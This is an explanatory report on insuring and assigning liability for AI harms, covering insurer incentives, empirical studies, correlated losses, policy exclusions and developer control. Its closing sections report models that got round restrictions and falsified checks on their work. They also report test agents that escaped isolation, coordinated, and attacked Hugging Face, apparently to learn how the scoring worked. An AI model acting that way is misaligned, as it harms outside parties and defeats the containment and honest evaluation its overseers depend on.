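The same is true of partial liability. Suppose victims of the $100 billion disaster could recover only a fifth of their losses in court. A fully informed insurer would charge the developer $0.4 billion if it spent nothing on safety, $0.2 billion if it spent $0.5 billion and $0.04 billion if it spent $1.2 billion. The developer's total costs, including safety spending, would be $0.4 billion, $0.7 billion and $1.24 billion, so it would spend nothing on safety. Logue's no-fault statute would avoid this problem for physical injuries if its benefits matched the victims' losses.

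### What an insurer can do

An insurer has a reason to want safer customers because, once it has collected the premium, it gains from every loss that does not happen, as the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* explains. An insurer that knows a cheap way to prevent accidents can also require customers to use it, lower their premiums by more than the precaution costs them, and win business from its rivals.

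Besides deductibles, insurers have several ways to act on this:

- **Pricing.** They can set each customer's premium by its own record or by the results of an inspection.
- **Inspection.** American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who visit power plants, and it adjusts each plant's premium according to what they find. Some car insurers fit devices that record how their customers drive.
- **Conditions.** They can refuse to cover a company until it adopts certain practices, or refuse to pay a claim if it broke the terms.

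Insurers can reduce the danger. American car insurers rated how well cars protected people in crashes long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for a law requiring airbags.

Insurers do not always leave part of the loss with the policyholder. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, found that American doctors typically had almost complete cover against malpractice claims, although theory predicts that insurers would make them pay a share. She argues that an insurer defends a doctor less vigorously in court if the doctor will pay part of the damages. Doctors and insurers therefore do without a deductible, even though it can make doctors more careful with patients.

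Basing premiums on a customer's accident record works only if accidents are common enough to produce a record. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, model an insurer that can see the losses from a medical AI system but not the company's effort to improve it. In their example, effort means collecting more training data, which reduces wrong diagnoses. Some of the losses come from unpredictable behaviour that effort cannot remove, so a loss does not prove that the company made too little effort. The insurer can choose only the premium and the share of losses it covers.

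A diagnostic system may examine thousands of patients, so an insurer can gradually learn how good it is from its mistakes. An insurer learns almost nothing about the risk of a rare disaster until one happens. In the earlier example, a developer that spent nothing on safety would have an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and one that spent $1.2 billion every year would have a 98 per cent chance. If neither had a disaster in that time, an insurer relying on their records could hardly tell them apart, so it would have to inspect their safety measures.

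### Do insurers act like regulators?

Some legal scholars think that insurers can do much of a safety regulator's job, but Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they point out that an insurer may not profit from making a customer safer, because once it has paid for the improvement, a rival can win the customer with a lower premium. They also say that a deductible is simply an absence of insurance, so the insurer deserves no credit for any care it encourages. Trout, who discusses their arguments at length, replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a great deal.

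A liability insurer can also reduce its losses without reducing harm. It pays only when its customer is liable, so hiding evidence of carelessness may save it as much money as preventing an accident. Trout cites research that found cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about their customers' security. Insurers that covered employers against discrimination claims concentrated on teaching them to avoid lawsuits. Insurers of company directors often did little to prevent misconduct. In each case the insurance protected the company without making it behave much better, and the cyber insurers also made their customers less accountable.

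Trout accepts these failures and tries to predict when they will occur. On his account, insurers work hardest to prevent losses under the following conditions:

- **The customer is large.** A detailed inspection costs too much for a household or small shop. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than the rest.
- **One loss could ruin the insurer.** It cannot then sell policies first and learn from the claims.
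- **The insurer specialises in one industry, or its customers own it.** Even Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialists can reduce losses effectively.
- **The insurer has few competitors.** It can then keep the benefit of its safety work.
- **Liability is clear and strict.** Lawyers have less room to argue a customer out of paying, so preventing accidents becomes the better investment.

If a single insurer covers a whole industry under negligence law, it may prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge reasonable care by what other companies do. Research that raised the standard would expose all the insurer's customers to more claims. Trout recommends strict liability partly for this reason.

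Insurance is also weak at preventing harms that take decades to appear, such as those from asbestos. As in France, a company's bad record can come too late to affect what it pays, and by then the manager who underpriced the policy has probably retired. Trout thinks that insurance could in principle do the most good in such cases, because companies have the least reason of their own to be careful, but that insurers are poorly equipped to do it.

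Trout is most critical of public compensation funds that charge everyone the same rate, and would accept one only alongside strict regulation. The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, one of Haykel's models, is such a fund and gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil.

Both sides can therefore explain most of the same cases. They disagree about how often insurers do more good than harm. Trout does not try to measure this. He relies mainly on theory and examples, and says that a thorough review of the evidence has yet to be done.

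### Deaths in mines and factories

Most American states introduced workers' compensation between 1911 and 1920. Because they did so in different years, researchers can compare death rates in states with the new system and states where workers still had to sue.

Price Fishback found in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987) that fatal coal mining accidents became more frequent when a state changed to workers' compensation. But James Chelius had found in *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976) that the rate of deaths caused by machinery fell after the change.

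The difference is probably that factory owners could prevent accidents more easily than mine owners could. The law gave both more reason to do so, because they now had to pay for injuries even when nobody could prove negligence. A factory owner could put guards on a machine. A coal miner worked mostly out of sight, was paid by the ton, and decided for himself when to stop digging and prop up the roof. Compensation made an accident less ruinous for his family, and his employer could not easily supervise him.

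In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989), Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi studied the mature system using federal records of workplace deaths in the 1980s. They found fewer deaths in places and industries with higher benefits. Their estimates imply that death rates would have been between a fifth and a third higher without workers' compensation. The likely reason is that a large employer's premium depends on its own accidents, so each death costs the employer more when benefits are generous.

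That estimate needs some caution because no state had abolished workers' compensation, so the researchers had to extrapolate from existing benefit levels. States with generous benefits may also differ in other ways that affect safety. However, deaths are a better measure than injuries, which workers may report more often when benefits rise. John Ruser found in 1985 that recorded injuries increased with benefits, but less so in large workplaces, whose premiums depended more on their own records. This fits the model's prediction that how an insurer sets its prices matters more than whether a company has insurance.

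In the French dispute over employers' carelessness, Sargos blamed guaranteed compensation, while Teissonnière blamed low payments. The American evidence from factories and from the 1980s favours Teissonnière. It does not settle the question for asbestos, because a count of sudden deaths misses diseases that appear decades later.

### Deaths on the road

In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied all fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. During that period, many states made insurance compulsory or adopted no-fault rules that restricted lawsuits between drivers.

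Cautious people are more likely to buy insurance, so comparing insured with uninsured drivers would be misleading. Cohen and Dehejia instead used new state laws requiring insurance to isolate drivers who bought it because they had to. They found that traffic deaths rose by about 2 per cent for every percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. No-fault laws also increased deaths, by roughly 6 to 10 per cent.

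Other researchers have not found this effect. David Loughran's 2001 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found no connection between no-fault laws and fatal accident rates. James Anderson, Paul Heaton and Stephen Carroll reviewed the research for RAND in *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (2010), which Trout reads as showing no conclusive evidence of more accidents in no-fault states. The harm Cohen and Dehejia reported is therefore possible but not established.

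Trout infers that insurers control moral hazard about equally well under both systems. A simpler explanation is that drivers are afraid of being hurt, which gives them a strong reason to avoid a crash whatever the law says about money. The executives of an AI company may be far from the people its products harm, so a finding that no-fault rules do not make drivers careless would give little reassurance that developers would stay careful.

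Monitoring by insurers seems to help prevent harm. According to Trout, a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers who let an insurer track their driving, in the hope of a discount, became 30 per cent safer. Safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer for tracking, so the offer might achieve less with reckless drivers.

### Fuel tanks and oil wells

Pollution is a closer comparison, because companies cause the harm and other people suffer it. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011). Many American states had funds that paid for cleaning up leaks and charged petrol stations the same fees whatever the condition of their tanks. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s, while neighbouring Illinois kept its own. Michigan's station owners then had to turn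 to private insurers, which charged more for old and leak-prone tanks.

The change reduced leaks in Michigan by more than 20 per cent, largely because owners closed or replaced bad tanks before they leaked. The companies were covered for leaks under both systems. The main difference was that the private premium depended on the risk, as in the last column of the earlier table. However, an insurer can easily check a fuel tank's age and type, while an AI model has no equally simple indicator of risk.

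Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) tests the judgment-proof problem, in which companies take too little care because bankruptcy would spare them from paying for all the harm they cause. Texas began to require oil and gas producers to hold a bond, a financial guarantee that pays for environmental damage if the company does not. About 6 per cent of producers left the market almost immediately. They were mostly small companies and tended to have poor environmental records. Groundwater pollution fell afterwards. Some of these companies had apparently been profitable only because they could go bankrupt and leave other people with the damage.

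Trout reports that insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have had little benefit and sometimes made companies more careless. He finds better results for rare, expensive accidents, which would be more relevant to frontier developers.

### What would an insurer gain from a safer AI developer?

Trout asks whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages, which he regards as about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025 he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could and that most start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI. Investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, and by September 2026 it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Reuters report, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*. But a high valuation does not mean that OpenAI has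 the cash to pay damages, and investors might refuse to provide more after a disaster.

Trout does not expect insurance to do much about the richest developers' inability to pay for all the harm they might cause, but he hopes it will correct other problems. Founders of technology companies tend to be overconfident, and developers compete so hard for customers that safety research may suffer. Each developer also has less reason to pay for research that its rivals can copy. An insurer with experience of catastrophes might give these problems more attention.

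But the insurer would not have much money at stake. Suppose the developer with $60 billion buys the $2 billion of cover that Trout would require, and the insurer can observe everything it does. If the developer raises its safety budget from $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion, the insurer's expected payment falls from $20 million a year to $4 million. The insurer could then offer a discount of about $16 million, which would be the right price for the risk to its own $2 billion, but the developer would ignore it because the change costs $700 million.

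A refusal to insure would be more effective. If the law required developers to carry insurance, an insurer could demand the larger safety budget as a condition of cover. In a competitive market the developer would look for an insurer that asked for less, which is one reason Trout prefers a single insurer for the industry. But he would also like the developers to own that insurer, so they would be deciding whether to make each other spend $700 million to save their insurer $16 million per company. They might agree if they feared that one developer's disaster would turn the public against all of them, as Trout thinks an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island could. Their motive would then be to protect the industry's reputation, and the insurance would mainly be a way to enforce the agreement.

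## Can AI harms be pooled like workplace and traffic accidents?

Workplace and car insurers can often predict roughly what all their customers' accidents will cost, even though they cannot know which customers will have one. An insurer of frontier developers would have only a few customers, and a fault in one model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses on the same day.

### What a risk pool needs

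The total cost is predictable enough under four conditions:

- **Many members.** Good and bad luck then roughly cancel out.
- **Similar and mostly independent losses.** One member's accident should not make another's more likely, and no member should account for most of the cost.
- **A stable record.** Past accidents show how often to expect new ones, as long as the activity has not changed much.
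- **No single loss beyond the pool's means.** Premiums and reserves must cover the worst event.

Workplace accidents meet these conditions well. France had about 750,000 of them a year around the time of the asbestos rulings, enough to estimate separate accident rates for sawmills and bakeries. An injury at a sawmill in Lyon does not make one at a bakery in Lille more likely. Even an explosion that kills fifty people costs little compared with the insurance contributions collected nationwide.

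Car insurers have millions of customers, and a crash rarely injures more than a few people. Ice can cause hundreds of crashes in one morning, so the losses aren't fully independent, but ice seldom covers a whole country for long.

Ewald argued that insurance treats harmful events as accidents with a known frequency, a description that fits sawmill accidents much better than it fits asbestos. That one material injured workers in many factories, and the claims came decades after insurers had set their premiums.

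### What correlation does to a pool

Suppose a pool has *n* members. Each member's yearly loss has a standard deviation of *s*, which measures how far the loss typically strays from its average. The correlation *r* measures how closely two members' losses move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move in step. If *r* is the same for every pair, the variance of the average loss (the square of its standard deviation) is

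*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

This follows from the variance of the total loss. The variances of the *n* members' losses add up to *ns*², and the covariances between each member and the *n* − 1 others add *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*². Dividing the sum by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss.

| Members | Correlation | Standard deviation of the average loss | Independent members that would spread the risk equally well |
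|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1% of *s* | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 32% of *s* | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 45% of *s* | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 77% of *s* | 1.7 |

If members' losses have a correlation of 0.1, a pool of 10,000 members reduces risk about as much as a pool of ten independent members. Adding more members barely helps, because the variance of the average loss can never fall below *rs*², where *r* is the correlation and *s* is the standard deviation of one member's loss. With *r* at 0.1, the standard deviation of the average loss stays above 31.6 per cent of *s* however many members join.

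If 10,000 hospitals each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $3 million in a year because of an AI agent, the expected loss per hospital is $30,000 and the standard deviation, *s*, is about $300,000. If the losses are independent, the average loss typically differs from $30,000 by about $3,000. If the correlation between any two hospitals' losses is 0.1, it typically differs by about $94,000, about three times the expected loss.

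An insurer might not notice such a correlation for a very long time. Suppose that in 999 years out of 1,000, each hospital has a 0.9 per cent chance of an accident, independently of the others. In the remaining year, a faulty update reaches all the hospitals and each loses $3 million. This produces a correlation of about 0.1. The insurer pays for about 90 accidents, or $270 million, in an ordinary year, but would owe $30 billion in the bad year. It has a 99 per cent chance of getting through its first ten years without a bad year, and its records would then look steady.

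### Many customers, few models

Insurers worry about a year in which many AI claims arrive at once. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. He was more concerned about "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", since many businesses build their AI tools on the same few models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), Aon's example of a loss the industry could not absorb was 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. At $1 million each, they would total $10 billion.

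The law firm Fasken made the same point in *Insurers Could Pull Back From AI Coverage* (2025), adding that traditional actuarial models are not designed for such losses. Losses can also be correlated within a single business. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* compares an employee's bad email, which reaches one customer, with a chatbot's bad answer, which may reach thousands.

Past AI losses are also a poor guide to future ones. A car insurer can use last year's crashes to predict next year's because the cars and drivers are mostly the same. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may have abilities and faults that the old one lacked. Some insurers respond by covering only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That keeps the insurer's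 information relevant, but a customer could lose its cover by switching to a newer model. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out much of modern AI.

A pool made up only of frontier developers would be even worse at spreading losses. They use similar methods, sell to many of the same customers and face the same hackers, and one court ruling on copyright could make several of them liable at once. Nobody has measured the correlation between their losses. If it were 0.5, five developers in a pool would each still face 77 per cent of the uncertainty they would face alone. This weakens the case for Trout's proposed mutual as a way to spread losses, so the case rests mainly on the mutual's ability to inspect its members.

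However, reinsurers, which insure other insurers, can pool AI risks with unrelated risks such as earthquakes and shipwrecks. This works if the limit on each AI policy is small compared with the reinsurer's other business. It works less well if a faulty model also causes claims under the reinsurer's cyber, property and liability policies.

### Ordinary harms and catastrophes

Most AI harms so far resemble ones that insurers already cover. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) reviews the existing types of policy. For example, product liability insurance may cover a self-driving car crash, and employment practices insurance may cover discrimination by a hiring tool. Cyber or property insurance may pay if an AI logistics platform fails and interrupts a company's supplies.

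In April 2026 a coding agent deleted databases and their backups at PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after staff approved a transfer on a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary described a lawsuit that did not exist. The company claims that customers cancelled contracts and that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024.

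An insurer could pool losses like these if they had different causes, and it would have some data. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FBI recorded $893 million of reported losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025, and AI-related lawsuits increased almost tenfold between 2021 and 2025.

But a harm that is small for each victim can still be impossible to pool if it strikes many victims at once. If an AI agent deletes patient records because one hospital gave it too much access, that is an ordinary accident. The same deletion might ruin the insurer if it came from a fault in a model that every hospital uses. Bloomberg Law lists a cyberattack that spreads through a shared vendor among the severe events that insurance may cover. For an insurer, such an attack may have more in common with a catastrophe than with a robot that injures a worker.

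A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would meet none of the four conditions for pooling. The pool would have few members, their risks would be correlated, there is no record of such catastrophes, and one event could cost more than the pool holds. Bloomberg Law adds that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI harms civilisation as a whole.

### Would wider liability make compensation more expensive?

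Pooling ordinary harms also costs money. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues that strict liability would greatly increase the overlap between companies' liability insurance and victims' own insurance. Strict liability might make products safer, but people would still be worse off if they valued the extra safety less than the extra cost of insurance.

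Suppose a million people use an AI device, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of an injury that costs $50,000 to treat. Health insurance for these injuries costs each user $50 a year. Under negligence law, only one victim in five wins a claim, so the maker's liability insurance adds $10 to the device's price. Each user pays $60 in all.

Under strict liability, every victim can claim. Suppose that leads the maker to prevent a fifth of the injuries. The health insurance and the liability insurance then cost $40 each, so a user pays $80. Together, the million users pay $20 million more and avoid 200 injuries, or $100,000 per injury avoided. Some of the money goes back to injured users as a second payment for the same treatment, but few people would choose to buy such double coverage.

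Whether $100,000 is too much depends on the injury, since it might be too little for a lost eye and too much for a broken wrist. The result also depends on whether health insurers can recover their costs from the maker. If they could, they could reduce their premiums, and most of the duplication would disappear apart from the legal costs.

Geistfeld's argument is weaker for catastrophes. Many victims would not be the developer's customers, so they would not have paid for its insurance through higher prices. Their own insurance might not pay, because the policy excluded the event or the insurer had failed.

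### What insurers now exclude

The Insurance Services Office, a part of Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, the policy that businesses buy for ordinary claims by other people. National Law Review describes them:

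- **CG 40 47** excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation.
- **CG 40 48** excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

If a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure her, CG 40 47 would probably exclude her claim against the shop, but CG 40 48 would not. CG 40 47 excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, so an insurer might refuse to pay even when the AI was only one of several causes.

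The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed going further by excluding claims related to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could include using ordinary office software with an AI feature. Verisk is considering optional exclusions for AI agents.

Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 American states. Rosanes (2026) notes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the missing cover. But the number of filings exaggerates the change, because insurers do not have to use the exclusions they file, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, told a regulator that it had no plans to apply the AI exclusions it had requested.

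Most AI cover is still "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions AI losses nor excludes them. Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is silent, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Insurers have therefore pooled a large amount of AI risk without measuring it or charging for it, which explains why they want the option to exclude it. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers, saying that exclusions would be a "backward step" and cause more disputes. Marsh acts for the companies that buy insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad.

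Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Leading ones now state that their cover for security failures includes those caused by AI. But many set a low sublimit, a separate maximum for one type of claim. A business with $5 million of cyber cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for damage caused by an intruder, so they might not pay for something like the PocketOS deletion, where the company's own agent used a valid password. Some also exclude any AI failure that affects many customers at once, so the insurer covers losses it can pool while customers bear the correlated ones.

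These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they matter to developers as well. If the hospital's insurer refuses to pay, the hospital has to pursue the developer itself.

### How much cover can a developer buy?

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. According to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, although sources disputed the amount. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that both companies were considering using investors' money to pay for lawsuits because insurers would not provide enough cover.

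Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, but it could afford the rest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026. A $50 million policy would add less than 0.04 per cent to that. Developers still have a reason to buy small policies, because a policy can reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has tested the model and accepted some of the risk.

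On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that the harm from an AI catastrophe may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate", as CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving", according to National Law Review, and says it may be unable to get some types of cover on reasonable terms or at all.

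Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the filing discloses rising costs for directors' insurance and uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a limit. Such promises concentrate losses on Anthropic rather than pool them, because if one fault harms many of those parties, Anthropic must cover all their losses.

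Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly so that shareholders cannot later say they weren't warned. Anthropic's statement is therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about insurance, because it is consistent with what insurers and brokers have said and with the small limits they offer. The warning does not seem to have frightened investors, who ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to reports mentioned by Bloomberg Law.

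### Have insurers solved this problem before?

Insurers now cover part of the risk from nuclear accidents, terrorism and cyberattacks, all of which once looked uninsurable. This is the best argument that AI catastrophes could someday be insured, but the three markets developed in different ways.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators share the losses that exceed their private insurance. Insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after the September 2001 attacks, and the government now shares the most extreme losses. In both cases the law removed the largest losses from the insurers' pool, as the proposed AI backstops would.

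Cyber insurance is a more useful comparison, because private insurers built the market largely without such help, even though one piece of malicious software can harm thousands of companies. Semafor reports that insurers made massive losses on cyber risks in the 2010s before they raised premiums, narrowed their cover and improved their models. Trout judges their record more favourably, using the loss ratio (claims paid divided by premiums collected). Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 per cent, and a ratio above 90 per cent suggests that they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims.

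In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks spread around the world and caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. The loss ratio for American cyber insurance that year was only 32.4 per cent. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers in many countries and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, again without a large rise in premiums. Trout concludes that insurers had priced such events fairly well.

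The 2017 loss ratio for cyber policies is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out claims made under other kinds of insurance. Merck, an American drug company, claimed about $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property insurance. NotPetya was partly a silent cyber loss, and a large AI failure today could similarly lead to claims under policies that never mention AI. Trout also acknowledges that cyber insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding or limiting cover for catastrophes.

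Predictions of the worst cyber losses also vary widely. Trout lists estimates from $23.8 billion to $1.1 trillion, though some count only insured losses and others count damage to the whole economy over five years. He thinks comparable estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten, which is still a wide range for an insurer deciding how much to hold in reserve.

Pricing each customer's risk is harder than pricing the total risk. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work Trout discusses, expect insurers to struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, as they have with customers for cyber insurance. Premiums would depend on crude measures such as a company's size and the industries it sells to. Trout replies that even a crude premium could discourage developers from releasing models too quickly or too widely. Insurers could also refuse to cover companies that lack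 certain protections, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step.

Insurers' experience of COVID-19 supports Trout's view that they cope much better with known dangers than with ones they have not considered. Life insurers, which include pandemics in their models, came through fairly well. Property insurers had not realised how much a pandemic could cost them and made substantial losses. Cyber insurers' loss ratios also jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic's effect on cybercrime. An insurer of frontier developers could plan for a blackout or an engineered virus, because people have already described how AI might cause one, but it would be much less prepared for a disaster that nobody had thought of.

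## What difference does the developer's control make?

The developer's control over an AI model affects who ought to pay for the harm it causes. Two drivers who collide have usually endangered each other, and either might have braked in time. But an AI developer decides how to build a model and when to run it, and if the model shuts down a town's power grid, the residents could have done nothing to prevent it. The developer's control also raises a doubt about whether insurance can cover the harm, because insurance covers only accidents, and a loss that the developer chose to risk may not be an accident.

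### Risks that people impose on each other

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, called the ordinary risks of driving reciprocal because each driver endangers the others about as much as they endanger him. It is therefore fair for them all to accept those risks, and a driver should pay damages only for adding to them, for instance by speeding. A nonreciprocal risk is greater than the risks the victim imposes in return, and different in kind. Fletcher thought that anyone who creates such a risk should normally pay for the harm, even if taking the risk was reasonable.

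Two aeroplanes in the same airspace endanger each other, so after a mid-air collision a side seeking damages has to show that the other was careless. A family whose house lies under the flight path does not endanger the plane, and under the American rules that Fletcher described, the plane's owner and pilot are strictly liable if it crashes into the house.

In another of his examples, from Minnesota in 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to a dock during a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship battered the dock and caused $500 of damage. The court accepted that the captain's decision was reasonable but still made the shipping company pay.

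A frontier developer resembles the plane's owner. If a runaway AI agent cuts off a family's electricity, the family has not exposed the developer to any comparable danger. Developers may endanger one another, as two pilots do, and so may businesses that run AI agents. If most businesses came to use such agents, accidents between them might start to resemble traffic accidents, but the family would still face a danger that it does not pose to the developer.

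For the same reason, it seems fairer for developers, rather than taxpayers, to finance a fund for victims, since most taxpayers are also exposed to the risk.

Fletcher allowed for excuses, for example that the defendant could not have known about the danger. In a later summary of the article, Fletcher (1986) wrote that people should be liable only for nonreciprocal risks, and only if they have no excuse for imposing them. A developer might therefore owe nothing for a danger that nobody could have foreseen, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi's fund would then help the victim. But since July 2026 no developer can plausibly claim not to know that an agent might attack another company's computers.

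Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason for Fletcher's principle and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. In the blackout case, the first leads to the same conclusion as Fletcher's principle, because only the developer could have avoided the risk. The second gives a less clear answer, because the family may use AI models every day and pay very little for them.

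### When only one side can prevent the accident

Economists also care about who could have avoided an accident. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared the two rules only by how well they encourage people to reduce accident losses. He assumed that the legal system costs nothing to run and that people care only about average results, and he did not consider how the rules distribute money.

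Drivers and cyclists both need a reason to be careful. If drivers had to pay for every collision with a cyclist, whatever the cyclist did, cyclists would have no financial reason to buy lights. The law can solve that problem by refusing or reducing compensation for careless cyclists. It cannot so easily make both sides limit how much they travel. Each extra journey adds some danger even when everyone is careful, but only the side that bears the losses has a financial reason to travel less. Shavell showed that no liability rule gives both sides the right incentive to limit their travel.

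When victims can do nothing to reduce the risk, the law can put the whole loss on the developer without making anyone else careless. Strict liability also has an advantage over negligence in such cases, because it gives the developer a reason to do dangerous things less often as well as more carefully.

Suppose a developer tests its agents on computers connected to the internet. It takes every precaution a court would consider reasonable, but each test still creates an expected loss of $30 million for other people. The developer runs the most valuable tests first.

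| Tests in a year | Total value to the developer | Expected harm to others | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| 2 | $160 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| 3 | $200 million | $90 million | **$110 million** |
| 4 | $220 million | $120 million | $100 million |
| 5 | $225 million | $150 million | $75 million |

Under negligence law, a careful developer owes nothing, so it runs all five tests, even though the fifth is worth only $5 million to it. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm and stops after three tests, the best number for society.

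As with safety spending, insurance keeps this advantage only if the premium changes with the risk. Here, the premium would have to rise with each test, much as Trout's fee would rise with each training run.

In many AI accidents, the victim could also have done something to prevent or reduce the harm. The man with the penicillin allergy could not have, but the hospital with the patient records could have kept more recent backups, and it would have less reason to do so if the developer always had to pay for its losses.

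Workplaces vary in the same way. A coal miner decided when to prop up the roof, but a worker in an asbestos factory had no control over the dust. The victims' lack of control therefore distinguishes AI from traffic much more clearly than from work.

### The decisions behind a model

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan goes through the development of a modern model step by step and shows which parts the developer chooses and which it can only influence.

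A model consists of a vast array of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. The developer chooses the training data, the computing power and the model's general structure, but no engineer writes the weights. They start out more or less random. A learning algorithm then gives the model an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, compares the model's output with the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly. After enough repetitions, the model is good at predicting the next word.

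The developer then trains the model further by rewarding some outputs over others. It may use examples that people have approved, or set problems in mathematics and programming that a computer can check. The developer chooses what to reward, but the model may still learn behaviour the developer did not want. Ramakrishnan cites a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Companies told METR about models that got round restrictions or falsified checks on their own work, and METR inferred that the training rewards had caused this behaviour.

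The developer also decides whether to connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. Without such tools, the model could produce text but could not break into anything.

Developers can test a model's abilities and how often it behaves badly. They cannot be sure of finding everything, because a little extra training or better software around the model may bring out abilities that the tests missed. Some of the most effective ways of using a model become clear only after release.

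The developer chooses how to release a model. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests, publish them for anyone to download and change, or choose something in between, such as giving trusted organisations early access. Anthropic released one recent model only to selected organisations at first, including some that look after critical infrastructure.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can watch for suspicious use, check customers' identities, close accounts and retrain the model. These measures often fail. Britain's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although the best safeguards took longer to defeat. The developer must also protect the weights from thieves, who could use the model without any of these controls.

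Some risks arise before any customer has access to the model. Developers use their most powerful models internally, especially to speed up their own research. Ramakrishnan describes the Hugging Face attack as the first known case of such a model escaping from a frontier developer and causing trouble outside it.

### What happened by chance in 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. METR's investigators (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring system worked.

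As far as anyone has reported, nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or expected hundreds of agents to cooperate. From the company's side, those parts of the event happened by chance. But OpenAI decided to test this ability, to run more than a thousand agents, and to rely on barriers that failed.

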